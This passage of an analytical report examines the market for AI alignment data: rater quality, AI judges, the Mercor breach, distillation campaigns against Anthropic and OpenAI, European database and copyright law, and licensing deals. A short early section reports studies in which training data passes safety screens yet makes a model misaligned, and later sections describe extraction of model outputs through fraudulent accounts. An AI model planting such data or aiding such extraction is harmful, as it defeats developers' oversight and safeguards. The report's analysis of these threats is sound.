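Honest work can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs. According to 硅星人Pro, OpenAI stopped using it after an audit of 138 tasks found material faults in 59.4% of them. The rate for the whole benchmark may differ, depending on how OpenAI chose the tasks. Preference data can't be checked by running it, as software can, so there is little reason to expect fewer mistakes there.

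Laboratories have become stricter buyers. 硅星人Pro describes them calculating the return on each purchase, training models with and without a batch to see what it adds, and blacklisting suppliers whose data turns out to be a mess. These checks put pressure on vendors, whose next order depends on the result, but do much less to identify a careless rater among the hundreds who worked on a batch.

### Why inspection on delivery is not enough

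A buyer who screens records before training can still miss harmful ones. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that data with little effect by itself can change a model's behaviour once a developer adds clean data.

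Buyers therefore have to test the trained model as well as the data, and it helps to know who made each record and how. A laboratory could hold back part of the price until the model passes those tests. But this is a hard contract for a vendor to accept, because an honest vendor could lose money over other training data that the laboratory added and the vendor never saw.

The limits of screening matter even more when a small developer downloads a free dataset, because the developer may have no vendor to hold responsible and too little money for extensive tests.

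### What AI graders replace

Many developers now use AI feedback, in which a model judges the answers instead of a person. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found AI models more efficient and reliable than its human annotators on mathematics and code, partly because few annotators were expert in every kind of problem. Combining people and AI gave the best results. People with AI help scored 87% on one measure, against 81% for people alone, but only 77% against 76% on another.

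Three other studies tested AI judges on different kinds of work. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a model decided whether answers broke particular rules. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) used a text-classification task, and *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared AI judges with the majority preference of three experts.

| Task | People with each other | AI with people |
|---|---|---|
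| Spotting broken rules (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 88.9% | 86.7% |
| Classifying text (*Who Annotates in NLP?*) | 79.2% | 79.9% (best model) |
| General preferences (*TaP*) | near 80% | about 80% to 90% |
| Experts' preferences (*Training AI Co-Scientists*) | not given here | 50.0% to 75.3% |

AI judges matched or nearly matched human agreement where the task had clear rules or the preferences were general. They were less dependable on the experts' preferences. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts 75.3% of the time, but Claude-4-Sonnet did no better than chance. A majority vote among three AI judges reached 69.2%, below the best judge alone. Newer models may do better, but a buyer would have to compare them with experts to find out.

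AI judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), ChatGPT agreed with itself 91% to 97% of the time when it repeated a task, while trained annotators agreed with each other 79% of the time. But the correlation between agreement and accuracy was only 0.36. Models can also share a bias. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which served as the judge for several early datasets, favoured its own answers and those of models trained to write like it.

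AI labels are much cheaper than human ones. In NVIDIA's dataset, a prompt and its two answers average about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,500 tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for. Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and writes 300 tokens to explain its choice. The label then costs 0.6 cents, compared with the 10 to 70 cents that *Skywork-Reward-V2* reported for a human comparison. Five minutes of a specialist's time at $75 an hour would cost $6.25.

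At these prices, a buyer might let a model label everything and pay people to recheck one pair in ten. If each recheck costs 70 cents, the average cost is 7.6 cents a pair, of which 7 cents goes to people. The buyer needs far fewer human labels but relies more on each one, so it has a stronger reason to pay for careful work.

Specialists are the hardest raters to replace. Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well a model acting as a specialist compares with a real one. They also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, despite having the strongest models. This is reasonable evidence that the companies found specialists' labels worth buying, but not that every kind of human label is worth buying.

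Raters also supply facts about what people want. A model can guess which letter tenants would prefer, but somebody has to ask tenants to check the guess. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends publishing each rater's choice instead of only the average, so that developers can see where groups differ.

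## Leaks and distillation: whether alignment data needs a property right

A laboratory that pays for careful human judgements usually wants to be the only one to profit from them. But thieves can copy the records, a vendor can sell similar ones to a competitor, and a competitor can train its own model on the answers of the laboratory's model. Each shortens the laboratory's lead time. A property right would lead to more alignment data only if such losses discourage laboratories from buying it and the right could prevent those losses.

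### The Mercor breach

In late March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, as Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data.

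The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) draws on court filings and the hackers' claims to list 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. Those items account for the whole four terabytes, and none of them is training data. Customers' datasets could still have leaked, because text takes up so little space that it would barely change the total. NVIDIA's 40,000 preference samples, for example, would fill about a thousandth of the space that the user database takes up. Nolan describes the reports of leaked customer datasets as unconfirmed.

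In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Kannegieter writes that the hackers allegedly asked $1 million for a non-exclusive copy of the data. Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million every day, so if the copy held even one week of their work, the hackers were asking less than a tenth of what Mercor had paid for that work. The price could also be low because the copy held little worth training on. Kannegieter says it is unclear how much annotated data the hackers had.

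Meta paused its work with Mercor, as a spokesman confirmed in a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by BHRRC, a business and human rights organisation. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. According to The Next Web, the laboratories were most alarmed by the possible loss of their methods, such as how they select data and what they tell raters to look for. A database right would not protect those methods, because it covers the contents of a collection. A competitor could read a stolen set of instructions and follow it without infringing.

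The breach does not seem to have frightened investors. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was discussing twice the price investors had paid in October. It raised money at that price in November.

### Vendors with several customers

A vendor can pass on valuable knowledge without copying any records. Google planned to leave Scale for this reason after Meta invested in it, and Buteau concludes in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* that a vendor's neutrality is now part of what it sells. Staff who change jobs create a similar risk. In September 2025, Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale executive who had joined Mercor. According to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025), Scale alleges that the executive took more than 100 confidential files, some about Scale's strategy for a major customer, and passed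 them to Mercor.

American vendors also sell to Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarises investigations by Forbes and by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The estimate comes from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. ChinaTalk named nine vendors, including Mercor and Surge, but its evidence was stronger for some than for others. Data it reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold Alibaba environments for training models in software engineering.

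These sales are small compared with American demand. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimates that each leading laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on annotation, twice the estimate for all six Chinese buyers combined. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, reports that one American vendor earned only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue in China, and that congressman Michael McCaul told vendors to stop this work if they want federal contracts. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that the American government can stop the sales under existing law.

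A property right would not stop leaks or distillation and might make them easier. A vendor that builds a ready-made dataset at its own expense would own the right and could license the data to anyone, including a Chinese laboratory. A laboratory that wants to be the only customer has to write exclusivity into its contract and pay for it.

Sales to rivals can also increase the supply of data. Suppose a dataset costs €3 million to make and is worth €1 million to each of four laboratories. A vendor will make it only if it can sell to at least three of them. Governments may have security reasons to forbid some of these sales, but losing customers will not encourage vendors to make more data.

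Chinese buyers have trouble with their own suppliers. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes data theft in the domestic industry, where a single record of real user behaviour can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, well over $100. Buyers' blacklists of bad suppliers do little against theft, because a stolen record trains a model just as well as one obtained honestly.

### Learning from a model's answers

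Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose a developer has paid annotators to give higher scores to answers that warn against taking ibuprofen with warfarin, and its model, trained on those scores, now gives such warnings. A competitor can ask that model thousands of medical questions and train its own model on the replies. The competitor's model then learns much of what the first model learned from the scores, even though the competitor never sees them.

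The saving can be very large. Say the tenancy-law dataset's €3 million cost paid for 30,000 demonstrations at €100 each. If using a model trained on it costs €10 per million tokens and each answer takes 500 tokens, 30,000 answers cost €150. They will be worse than the originals, because the model makes mistakes that the lawyers did not, but the competitor may find them good enough.

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) calls that use legitimate. The same statement accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some of DeepSeek's requests, Claude graded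 answers against a rubric, so its scores could replace human preference data.

In September Anthropic published much larger numbers and attributed campaigns to seven laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives figures for five of them. The figures cover different periods, so the last column below gives daily averages.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
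|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

On 30 September OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' "protected reasoning", the private working behind an answer. The earliest activity was in the first week of July. OpenAI said the operators had not broken into a database or reached stored conversations. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI blamed Moonshot.

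American security agencies had already backed the laboratories. In an advisory of 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that distillation is at the core of the companies' development strategy and makes building a leading model much faster and cheaper.

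China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". EconoTimes quotes no reply from the accused companies. The ministry had countered in July that many American firms had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). In September China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, as Martindale reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

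Critics of Anthropic pointed to its own record. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that the company paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. This record does not make the accusations against the Chinese developers less likely to be true, but it matters for drafting a new right, because a rule that stops a rival from learning from Claude's answers might also stop Anthropic from learning from other people's writing.

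Anthropic says that the February campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and using software tools, and that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. If so, the competitors mainly wanted skills that customers pay for. A right against distillation would then mostly raise the return on data that laboratories already have good reason to buy, and add little to the return on safety data.

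### Whether a made-to-order dataset qualifies

A preference dataset probably counts as a database under European law, since each record is useful by itself and a developer can look it up. The law also requires substantial investment, which is harder to show because the European court counts the cost of obtaining existing material but not the cost of creating it. If someone commissions a housing lawyer to write a reply to an invented tenant, the lawyer's fee is almost certainly a cost of creation, because the reply did not exist before.

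Preferences are a less clear case. A company that asks a thousand tenants whether they would rather hear from their landlord by post or by email is collecting opinions that many of them already hold. The British Horseracing Board's similar argument failed because only the Board could make a horse an official runner. Nobody has such control over tenants' opinions, and a competitor could ask the same people.

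But most preference data compares two answers that a model has just written. Raters can't have an opinion of an answer before reading it, so they form their judgement during the paid work. Ordinary preference data therefore seems to be created rather than collected, in which case the cost of the ratings would not count. Red-teaming data is harder to classify. The tester writes a new attack, but the weakness it exposes was already in the model, so a court might treat the attack as a creation and the outcome as an observation.

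Spending on verification is more likely to qualify. Golden questions hidden in a rater's weekly work would probably not count, because they are part of producing the ratings. A company that gathers five existing datasets and pays lawyers €200,000 to correct them would probably qualify, especially since a German court has accepted an investment of €4,000. The law could then give fifteen years of protection to the company that checked the data and none to the company that spent €3 million making it.

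Even a dataset that qualifies would get limited protection, and American vendors and laboratories could not claim it directly. Boiko (2026) points out in *Legality and Challenges of Web Scraping Databases in the European Union* that international treaties do not recognise the right, and finds that enforcing it against large-scale automated collection is highly uncertain. The EU's text-and-data-mining exception also lets people run automated analysis on material they can lawfully access. Owners can opt out unless the analysis is for scientific research.

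### Whether answers or weights qualify

A competitor that distils a model collects answers that the model generates on request, not the training dataset. One answer is not a database, and any searchable collection of thousands of them would be the competitor's work. The developer invested in a system that creates answers, which is again a kind of investment the database right does not protect.

A claim might succeed if the model repeated a large part of a protected dataset word for word. Usually, though, its answers convey only what it learned from the dataset, for example that taking ibuprofen with warfarin is dangerous, and the database right does not give anyone control over such facts.

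Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a legal commentary, argues that weights could qualify for protection as a database. The European court has read the word "database" broadly enough to include a topographical map, and the court considers whether the contents have value for any interested third party, not just for a typical user. The commentary also suggests that training organises information already in the data, so the cost of training might count as spending on obtaining or presenting that information. Retraining the model could then start a new fifteen-year term of protection.

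The commentary accepts that the investment requirement is hard to meet, because weights do not exist before training. The requirement of independent items looks at least as hard to meet, because a single weight means nothing on its own. Even if weights did qualify, the right would help only against someone who copied the weights file, which distillation does not require.

### What secrecy and contracts already cover

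Trade secret law protects information only while its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. American and European rules cover departing employees who take secrets, and people who acquire information they know, or ought to know, was obtained unlawfully. But both generally let people study a product on the open market to learn how it works, so a developer would struggle to show that its chatbot's public answers gave away a trade secret.

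| How the data escapes | Contract | Trade secret law | European database right |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee takes records to a competitor | Binds the employee | Covers the employee, and the competitor if it knew | Only if the dataset qualifies |
| A hacker sells a copy | Does not bind the hacker | Covers the hacker, and buyers who knew | Only if the dataset qualifies |
| A vendor makes similar data for a rival | Only if it forbids this | Only if the vendor uses the first buyer's secrets | No, because nobody copies the dataset |
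| A rival trains on a model's answers | Binds whoever accepted the terms | Probably not | Probably not |

A trade secret that becomes public knowledge loses its protection, even if a criminal published it. If the Mercor hackers had posted a customer's dataset publicly, a developer who found it a year later might have been free to use it. A property right would survive publication, and this is its clearest advantage over trade secret law. The owner would still have to prove that the developer trained on the data, which is difficult when developers keep their training data private.

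Contracts have a different gap, because they bind only those who accept them. Anthropic based its February complaint on its terms of service and regional restrictions, which do not bind a developer who gets the same answers from somebody else. A property right would apply to that developer too, at least in principle, but Anthropic would still need a court whose orders a company in China would obey. Lichtenberg reported that when Anthropic made the complaint, it had not announced any lawsuits and was relying on blocking access and asking for tighter export controls.

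Technical defences may achieve more than either kind of claim. In October, Anthropic said early results showed that its new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data, according to EconoTimes. At a 95% reduction, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have yielded as much data as about 7.5 million did before.

### The case for a new right

The existing right fits alignment data so badly that a legislature that wanted to protect this data would need a new one. The new right would have to cover data that people create. To deal with distillation, it would also have to stop competitors from training on a model's answers without permission.

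The best argument for such a right is that lead time is shrinking. Anthropic released a new model while it was watching MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model. A competitor still needs time to train on what it collects, but it can start collecting almost at once. The hypothetical coding comparisons cost €3 million and earn €2 million a year, so their maker needs a head start of eighteen months to break even. With two years, the maker would produce them without any right. If distillation cuts the head start to six months, the comparisons earn only €1 million, their maker loses €2 million, and the dataset becomes marginal.

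The evaluations of the European right do not refute this argument, because a database publisher in 2004 could keep most copiers out with passwords and contracts, while an AI company earns its money by giving out answers, which are all a distiller needs. Kannegieter raises a similar worry about theft, asking why anyone would invest in bespoke datasets if hacks let others use them for free, but his remedies are government help with cybersecurity and stronger export controls.

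### The case against

Spending on data has grown quickly without a property right. The American agencies say the distillation campaigns had begun by late 2024, and Mercor's breach came in March 2026, yet Mercor earned 70% more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. These figures do not show that copying is harmless, since spending might have grown faster without it. But people who want a new right should be able to point to worthwhile datasets that copying has deterred people from making, and neither the breach nor the laboratories' statements provide an example.

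A property right in a model's answers could also damage safety research. Outside auditors look for failures by sending a model thousands of questions and keeping the replies, which can closely resemble distillation. Academic groups build preference datasets from the answers of commercial models and often use those models as judges. If developers owned the answers, they could refuse permission to auditors whose findings they expected to dislike, and a university comparing ten companies' models might need ten licences.

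Technical defences already cause a small version of this problem. Anthropic says its safeguards could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. At that rate, an audit of 100,000 questions would have fewer than 100 blocked. An auditor might have more blocked than average, because such defences are designed to detect repeated questions on one subject. But an auditor can ask Anthropic for an exemption or test a different way, whereas a legal right would let the company sue over the finished research.

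Lawmakers could write an exception for safety research and independent audit. The 1996 directive is a discouraging precedent because its research exception is narrow and member states did not have to adopt it. A good exception would also need to cover commercial auditors without letting a competitor continue distilling by calling the work an audit.

For now, the case against a property right is stronger. The harm to research follows fairly directly from what the right would forbid, while the benefit depends on a loss of investment that the public figures do not show. A narrower law that forbade only the use of stolen datasets, even after publication, would avoid most of this harm, but it would do nothing about distillation.

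### Evidence that copying deters investment

Laboratories' budgets would be the best evidence of whether copying deters investment. Coding demonstrations are exposed to distillation because what they teach shows up in a model's answers. Private test questions are much less exposed, since the laboratory never trains on them. If copying deters investment, spending on demonstrations should have slowed relative to spending on tests once distillation became common. Suppose both grew by 60% a year until 2024, then growth in spending on demonstrations slowed to 30% while spending on tests kept growing at 60%. That 30-point gap would be meaningful evidence of deterrence, though part of it could come from laboratories replacing human demonstrations with AI-written ones.

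Anthropic's safeguards allow a cleaner comparison, because they reduced copying at one company at a known time. If fear of copying had been keeping Anthropic from buying data, it should now be ordering more of the kinds that are exposed to copying than similar laboratories without such defences. Its total spending would be a poor test, since that also depends on how fast the company is growing.

Meta's orders after the Mercor breach would also be useful evidence. The breach reduced the supply of data if Meta dropped some datasets because it no longer trusted anyone to keep them secret, but not if it gave the same work to another vendor. Vendors may also have rejected plans for ready-made datasets because they expected a buyer to pass the data on. A few such plans, with their costs and expected sales, would be better evidence about deterrence than another year of industry revenue figures.

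## Licensing deals for existing text and datasets

A licence gives a developer permission to use material that somebody else already holds. Developers have signed dozens of large licensing deals in the past few years, but firms seldom base licences on Europe's database right.

### What developers have paid

Google agreed in 2024 to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) puts the total value of Reddit's data licences at $203 million by early 2024. None of it went to the volunteers who wrote the posts. The table gives other prices that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected from company filings, announcements and news reports.

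| Material | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp's newspapers | OpenAI | over $250 million for five years |
| *New York Times* articles | Amazon | $20–25 million a year |
| Wiley's scientific publications | Anthropic, Amazon and Perplexity | $23 million |
| Chegg's expert answers to homework questions | AI developers | $11 million in half a year |
| HarperCollins non-fiction | Microsoft | $5,000 a title |
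| Unpublished video | OpenAI and Meta | $1–4 a minute |
| Freepik's stock images | unnamed AI firms | 2–4 cents an image |

Sellers charge by the unit when the units are easy to count and worth roughly the same, as with images or minutes of video. For a newspaper archive or a stream of posts, the buyer usually pays a fixed fee for access over a set period. News Corp takes part of its fee in credits for OpenAI's services, which makes it harder to switch to another AI company.

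Most of these licences are non-exclusive, so the owner can license the same archive to several developers. This makes good use of data being nonrival, meaning that one developer's use leaves no less for others. OpenAI, however, paid extra for exclusive access to News Corp's articles.

Jia and colleagues found 73 deals, but only 16 have a published price. Their list omits deals that companies keep private and is skewed towards large American agreements in English.

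### Who gets the money

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count seven deals out of 24 that pay the people who made the material. They conclude that the other 17 reward only intermediaries, which overstates what their list shows. The list marks only about nine of those 17 as clearly paying creators nothing. The rest include deals with unclear terms, a free public dataset and Salesforce's purchase of a software company.

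Jia and colleagues found that only six of 73 deals share revenue with creators. They calculate that the published prices total $677.3 million and write that creators' royalties round to zero. But only one of the six revenue-sharing deals has a published amount, $2,500, which matches an author's half of the HarperCollins price for a single book. Creators' share is therefore unknown, though it is probably small.

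There are exceptions. Journalists at *Le Monde* receive 25% of the newspaper's revenue from AI licences, which they won through their union.

Giving creators a low share of licence income may be unfair without reducing the supply of text. News Corp pays its journalists a salary, and licence income could help it employ more of them. Reddit's users wrote without pay before the Google contract, and most still do. Paying them might bring in more posts, but it might also attract people who write filler.

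### What Anthropic's $1.5 billion bought

The largest payment for content in these records came from a lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a group of authors sued Anthropic over the books it had used to train Claude. In 2025 a federal court in California held that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. As Dai and colleagues explain, the court did not extend that ruling to books the company had downloaded from pirate websites.

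Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book for roughly half a million books. That is more than twice all the licence fees that Jia and colleagues could add up. The settlement compensates authors and publishers for past copying and requires Anthropic to delete the pirated files, but it does not license Anthropic to train on the books in future.

The $3,000 is therefore a poor guide to what a book is worth as training data. Under the court's ruling, Anthropic could have bought a copy of each book and trained on it without asking permission. At an assumed $20 a copy, half a million books would have cost $10 million. Most of the settlement reflects the legal risk of having used pirate sites.

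Even that risk depends on the judge. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, on very similar facts, a different judge ruled that Meta's training on pirated books was fair use, but said the plaintiffs might have won with better evidence. An American publisher negotiating a licence therefore can't be sure whether the developer needs one.

### A model of a market with one powerful buyer

Clear rights alone would not ensure that creators are paid enough. In the model by Dai and colleagues, a single AI firm underpays creators even though they own their work outright and can sell it without friction.

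In the model, every question from a user has a best answer, X, and each piece of content is an imperfect estimate of it. The estimate from creator i is

sᵢ = X + εᵢ + βᵢη

Here εᵢ is creator i's own error, which tends to shrink with effort. The term η is an error that many creators share, such as a common misconception about tenancy deposits. The coefficient βᵢ measures how strongly that shared error affects creator i, and is near zero for an original creator and high for one who mostly repeats what others believe.

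The firm first offers each creator a price per unit of effort. Each creator then works until the burden of one more unit would exceed the payment for it. The firm combines all the content into a single estimate of X, and its revenue rises in proportion to the precision of that estimate.

Suppose each hour that an original lawyer works adds €100 to the firm's revenue. As the lawyer tires, the cost to them of working rises steadily, from nothing at the start to €100 an hour by the end of the tenth hour. Society gains from all ten hours, but to get them the firm would have to pay €100 for every hour and would keep nothing. If it offers €50 an hour, the lawyer works five hours and the firm keeps €250, the most it can make. The five lost hours would have added €500 of revenue and cost the lawyer €375.

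Dai and colleagues prove that this halving holds for any creator with a β near zero. Effort falls less among creators who repeat one another. In a very large market where everyone shares the common error equally, they supply about 79% of the best amount of effort. That amount is already small, because the tenth article on the same rule adds little, so the firm saves little by cutting it further. Dai and colleagues call the difference an "originality penalty", meaning that original creators' effort falls more, not that they earn less per hour than imitators.

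A second version of the model covers how the market changes over time. As the AI improves, ordinary creators rely on it more and their errors become more alike. The firm pays everyone the same price because it can't tell who is original. That price stays low because repetitive material is worth less and less, and original creators may leave for better-paid work. If they all leave, the AI's precision can't rise above a certain level, however much repetitive material the firm buys.

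The proposed remedy is an intermediary that bargains for all creators together, somewhat like the societies that license music for songwriters. In the lawyer's case, it could set the price at €100 an hour, so that the lawyer works all ten hours. It would then charge the lawyer a fixed €250 and return that money to the firm. The firm would still make €250, and the lawyer's gain after costs would rise from €125 to €250.

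This solution assumes an intermediary that knows everyone's costs, originality and other opportunities. Dai and colleagues accept that a real intermediary would have to discover this information and would probably need an exemption from competition law. The solution also assumes a single buyer, but OpenAI, the most frequent buyer in Jia and colleagues' list, made only 24 of the 73 deals.

The model also assumes that the firm can pay for effort directly. Dai and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that AI companies write contracts around measurable quality, such as rubric scores or whether code passes its tests. The assumption is reasonable for expert demonstrations, but it fits preference data poorly because the buyer struggles to tell whether annotators chose carefully.

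Even if the law let an AI firm take finished work for free, the firm might pay people in advance to make new work. Dai and colleagues expect such contracts to work much like sales under property rights. Laboratories make contracts of this kind when they commission data, so any underpayment caused by a buyer's market power could also affect commissioned alignment data, and stronger copyright would not fix it.

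### When Europe requires a licence

European law has no general fair use doctrine, so whether a developer needs a licence depends largely on the text-and-data-mining exception, which limits both copyright and the database right. The exception requires lawful access, which includes access to content freely available online, according to *Text and data mining for AI training*, a guide by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

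Rightholders opt out by machine-readable means, such as metadata or a website's terms, and a commercial developer then needs their permission. A publisher who leaves an archive on the open web without opting out has little to sell to a developer that only wants to train on it.

How to opt out properly is still contested. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, writes that a court ruling on LAION, which makes open image datasets, set a higher technical standard for opt-outs but did not produce a common system. The European Commission has consulted on opt-out protocols that software could read and verify. In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for more transparency about training data and fair pay for creators. The Commission held a further consultation that autumn. These steps can lead to new legislation but do not themselves change the exception.

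The European Court of Justice now has its first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over the chatbot Gemini. The company says Google used its articles to train Gemini's models and reproduced the articles in Gemini's answers. The claim involves a story about bringing dolphins to Lake Balaton, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026).

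Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union summarised it in a press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He recommended that the court decline to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He added that the exception generally permits training on protected works. One condition is lawful access, which rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026).

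Szpunar was stricter about chatbots' answers. In his view, a chatbot does not infringe the publisher's right merely by retrieving an article and repeating its facts. It may infringe if it gets around a paywall or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original.

The opinion does not bind the court, which had not given judgment by late November. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) describes as provisional some of his views on questions that the court does not need to decide in this case. Two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are pending.

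Critics doubt that publishers can use their rights effectively. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 premises about the market in the opinion, 18 of them unsourced. The central premise is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, but Schrepel says no competition authority has found that they can. This objection fits the model by Dai and colleagues, in which a powerful buyer can still pay too little even when sellers have the right to refuse a sale.

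Governments may be able to help with the bargaining. In a separate case about a Belgian law, Advocate General Szpunar advised on 19 November that a member state may supervise negotiations between publishers and online services. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) notes that a state may also require the services to share the information needed to set a price. Under either measure, both sides must remain free to refuse a deal.

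If the court follows Szpunar on training, developers will pay mainly for archives whose owners have opted out, for material behind a login, and for news that chatbots retrieve live. A company that posts its preference data openly should then expect others to train on it unless it opts out. Whatever the court decides, developers will need the holder's agreement to use private records, such as a law firm's files or another company's chat logs, because they have no lawful access to them otherwise.

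### The price of a single record

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 letters that advisers have written to tenants, each worth €5 as training data. Negotiating with every adviser separately would cost far more than €5 a letter in staff time. If one charity holds all the letters and has the right to license them, a contract that takes €5,000 of legal work adds only 50 cents per letter. This is a large part of why licensing money goes to platforms and publishers.

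Checking the rights is expensive too, because licence information is often missing or wrong. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets that found over 70% omitted licence information. Among those that did state a licence, the error rate was above 50%. A developer who relies on the stated licence may therefore pay someone who had no right to license the data.

Even when the rights are clear, it is hard to say what one record is worth, because its value depends on what the buyer already has. Suppose two sets of letters would each raise a model's score on a housing-law test by 4 points, but would raise it by only 5 together because they overlap. If each point is worth €100,000, the two sets together are worth €500,000. Paying each seller for what its set adds on top of the other would give them €100,000 each and leave €300,000 with the buyer.

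Jia and colleagues suggest using the Shapley value, which averages what a dataset adds over every order in which the datasets could be combined. Set A adds 4 points if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, an average of 2.5. Set B has the same average, so each seller would receive €250,000.

This works for two sets but quickly becomes impractical with more. Thirty records can form more than a billion combinations, and an exact calculation would require training and testing a model on each one. Jia and colleagues propose estimating the value from small models trained on samples. They leave open whether such estimates hold for more complex methods such as reinforcement learning, for which developers use much of their preference data.

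Flat fees avoid the calculation but give sellers little reason to improve what they sell. A publisher on a fixed five-year fee earns nothing extra for correcting errors in its archive, at least until the contract is up for renewal.

### Archives that could serve as alignment data

A licence fee pays whoever holds the material now. It can't affect whether someone wrote a Reddit post in 2015, though the prospect of future fees might keep the site running. Most alignment data, by contrast, doesn't exist until somebody orders it. For example, no archive contains a comparison of two answers that a new model has just written, or an attack on a model released last week.

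Some existing archives are close to alignment training data. Chegg paid experts to answer students' homework questions long before AI companies wanted to buy the answers, which now serve as expert demonstrations. Reddit votes are rough preference data, because an early joke can collect more votes than a later correct answer.

Using these archives can also weaken the sites that produce them. Dai and colleagues note that traffic to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell significantly after ChatGPT appeared. Google has licensed the site's content, but a licensing fee won't replace the answers programmers no longer write there.

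Stored work records may be more useful. When a senior lawyer corrects a trainee's draft, the firm keeps a worse and a better version of the same letter, which is very close to a preference pair. Few prices for such records are public. The closest example in Oderinwale and Kazlauskas' list is a $200 million, three-year deal for anonymised patient and genetic data from Tempus, a health-data company. Many firms refuse to sell their work records.

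Privacy is another obstacle, because work records describe clients and patients who never agreed to the sale. In 2017 Britain's Information Commissioner found that a London hospital trust had not adequately told patients how it would use their data in a project with DeepMind. Removing names from a legal file may not make it anonymous if the facts of the dispute identify the people in it.

Conversation logs contain people's real requests, complaints and attempts at misuse. AI companies usually get them without paying cash, by offering a free or cheap service under terms that allow training on the conversations. A large laboratory therefore has little need to buy logs. Small developers and outside auditors would gain more from them, but the laboratory has reasons not to sell them, since they contain private conversations and evidence of its model's failures. Records of user behaviour sell for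 high prices in the Chinese data trade, which suggests strong demand. Some of that material is stolen, so the prices are a poor guide to what a lawful licence would cost.

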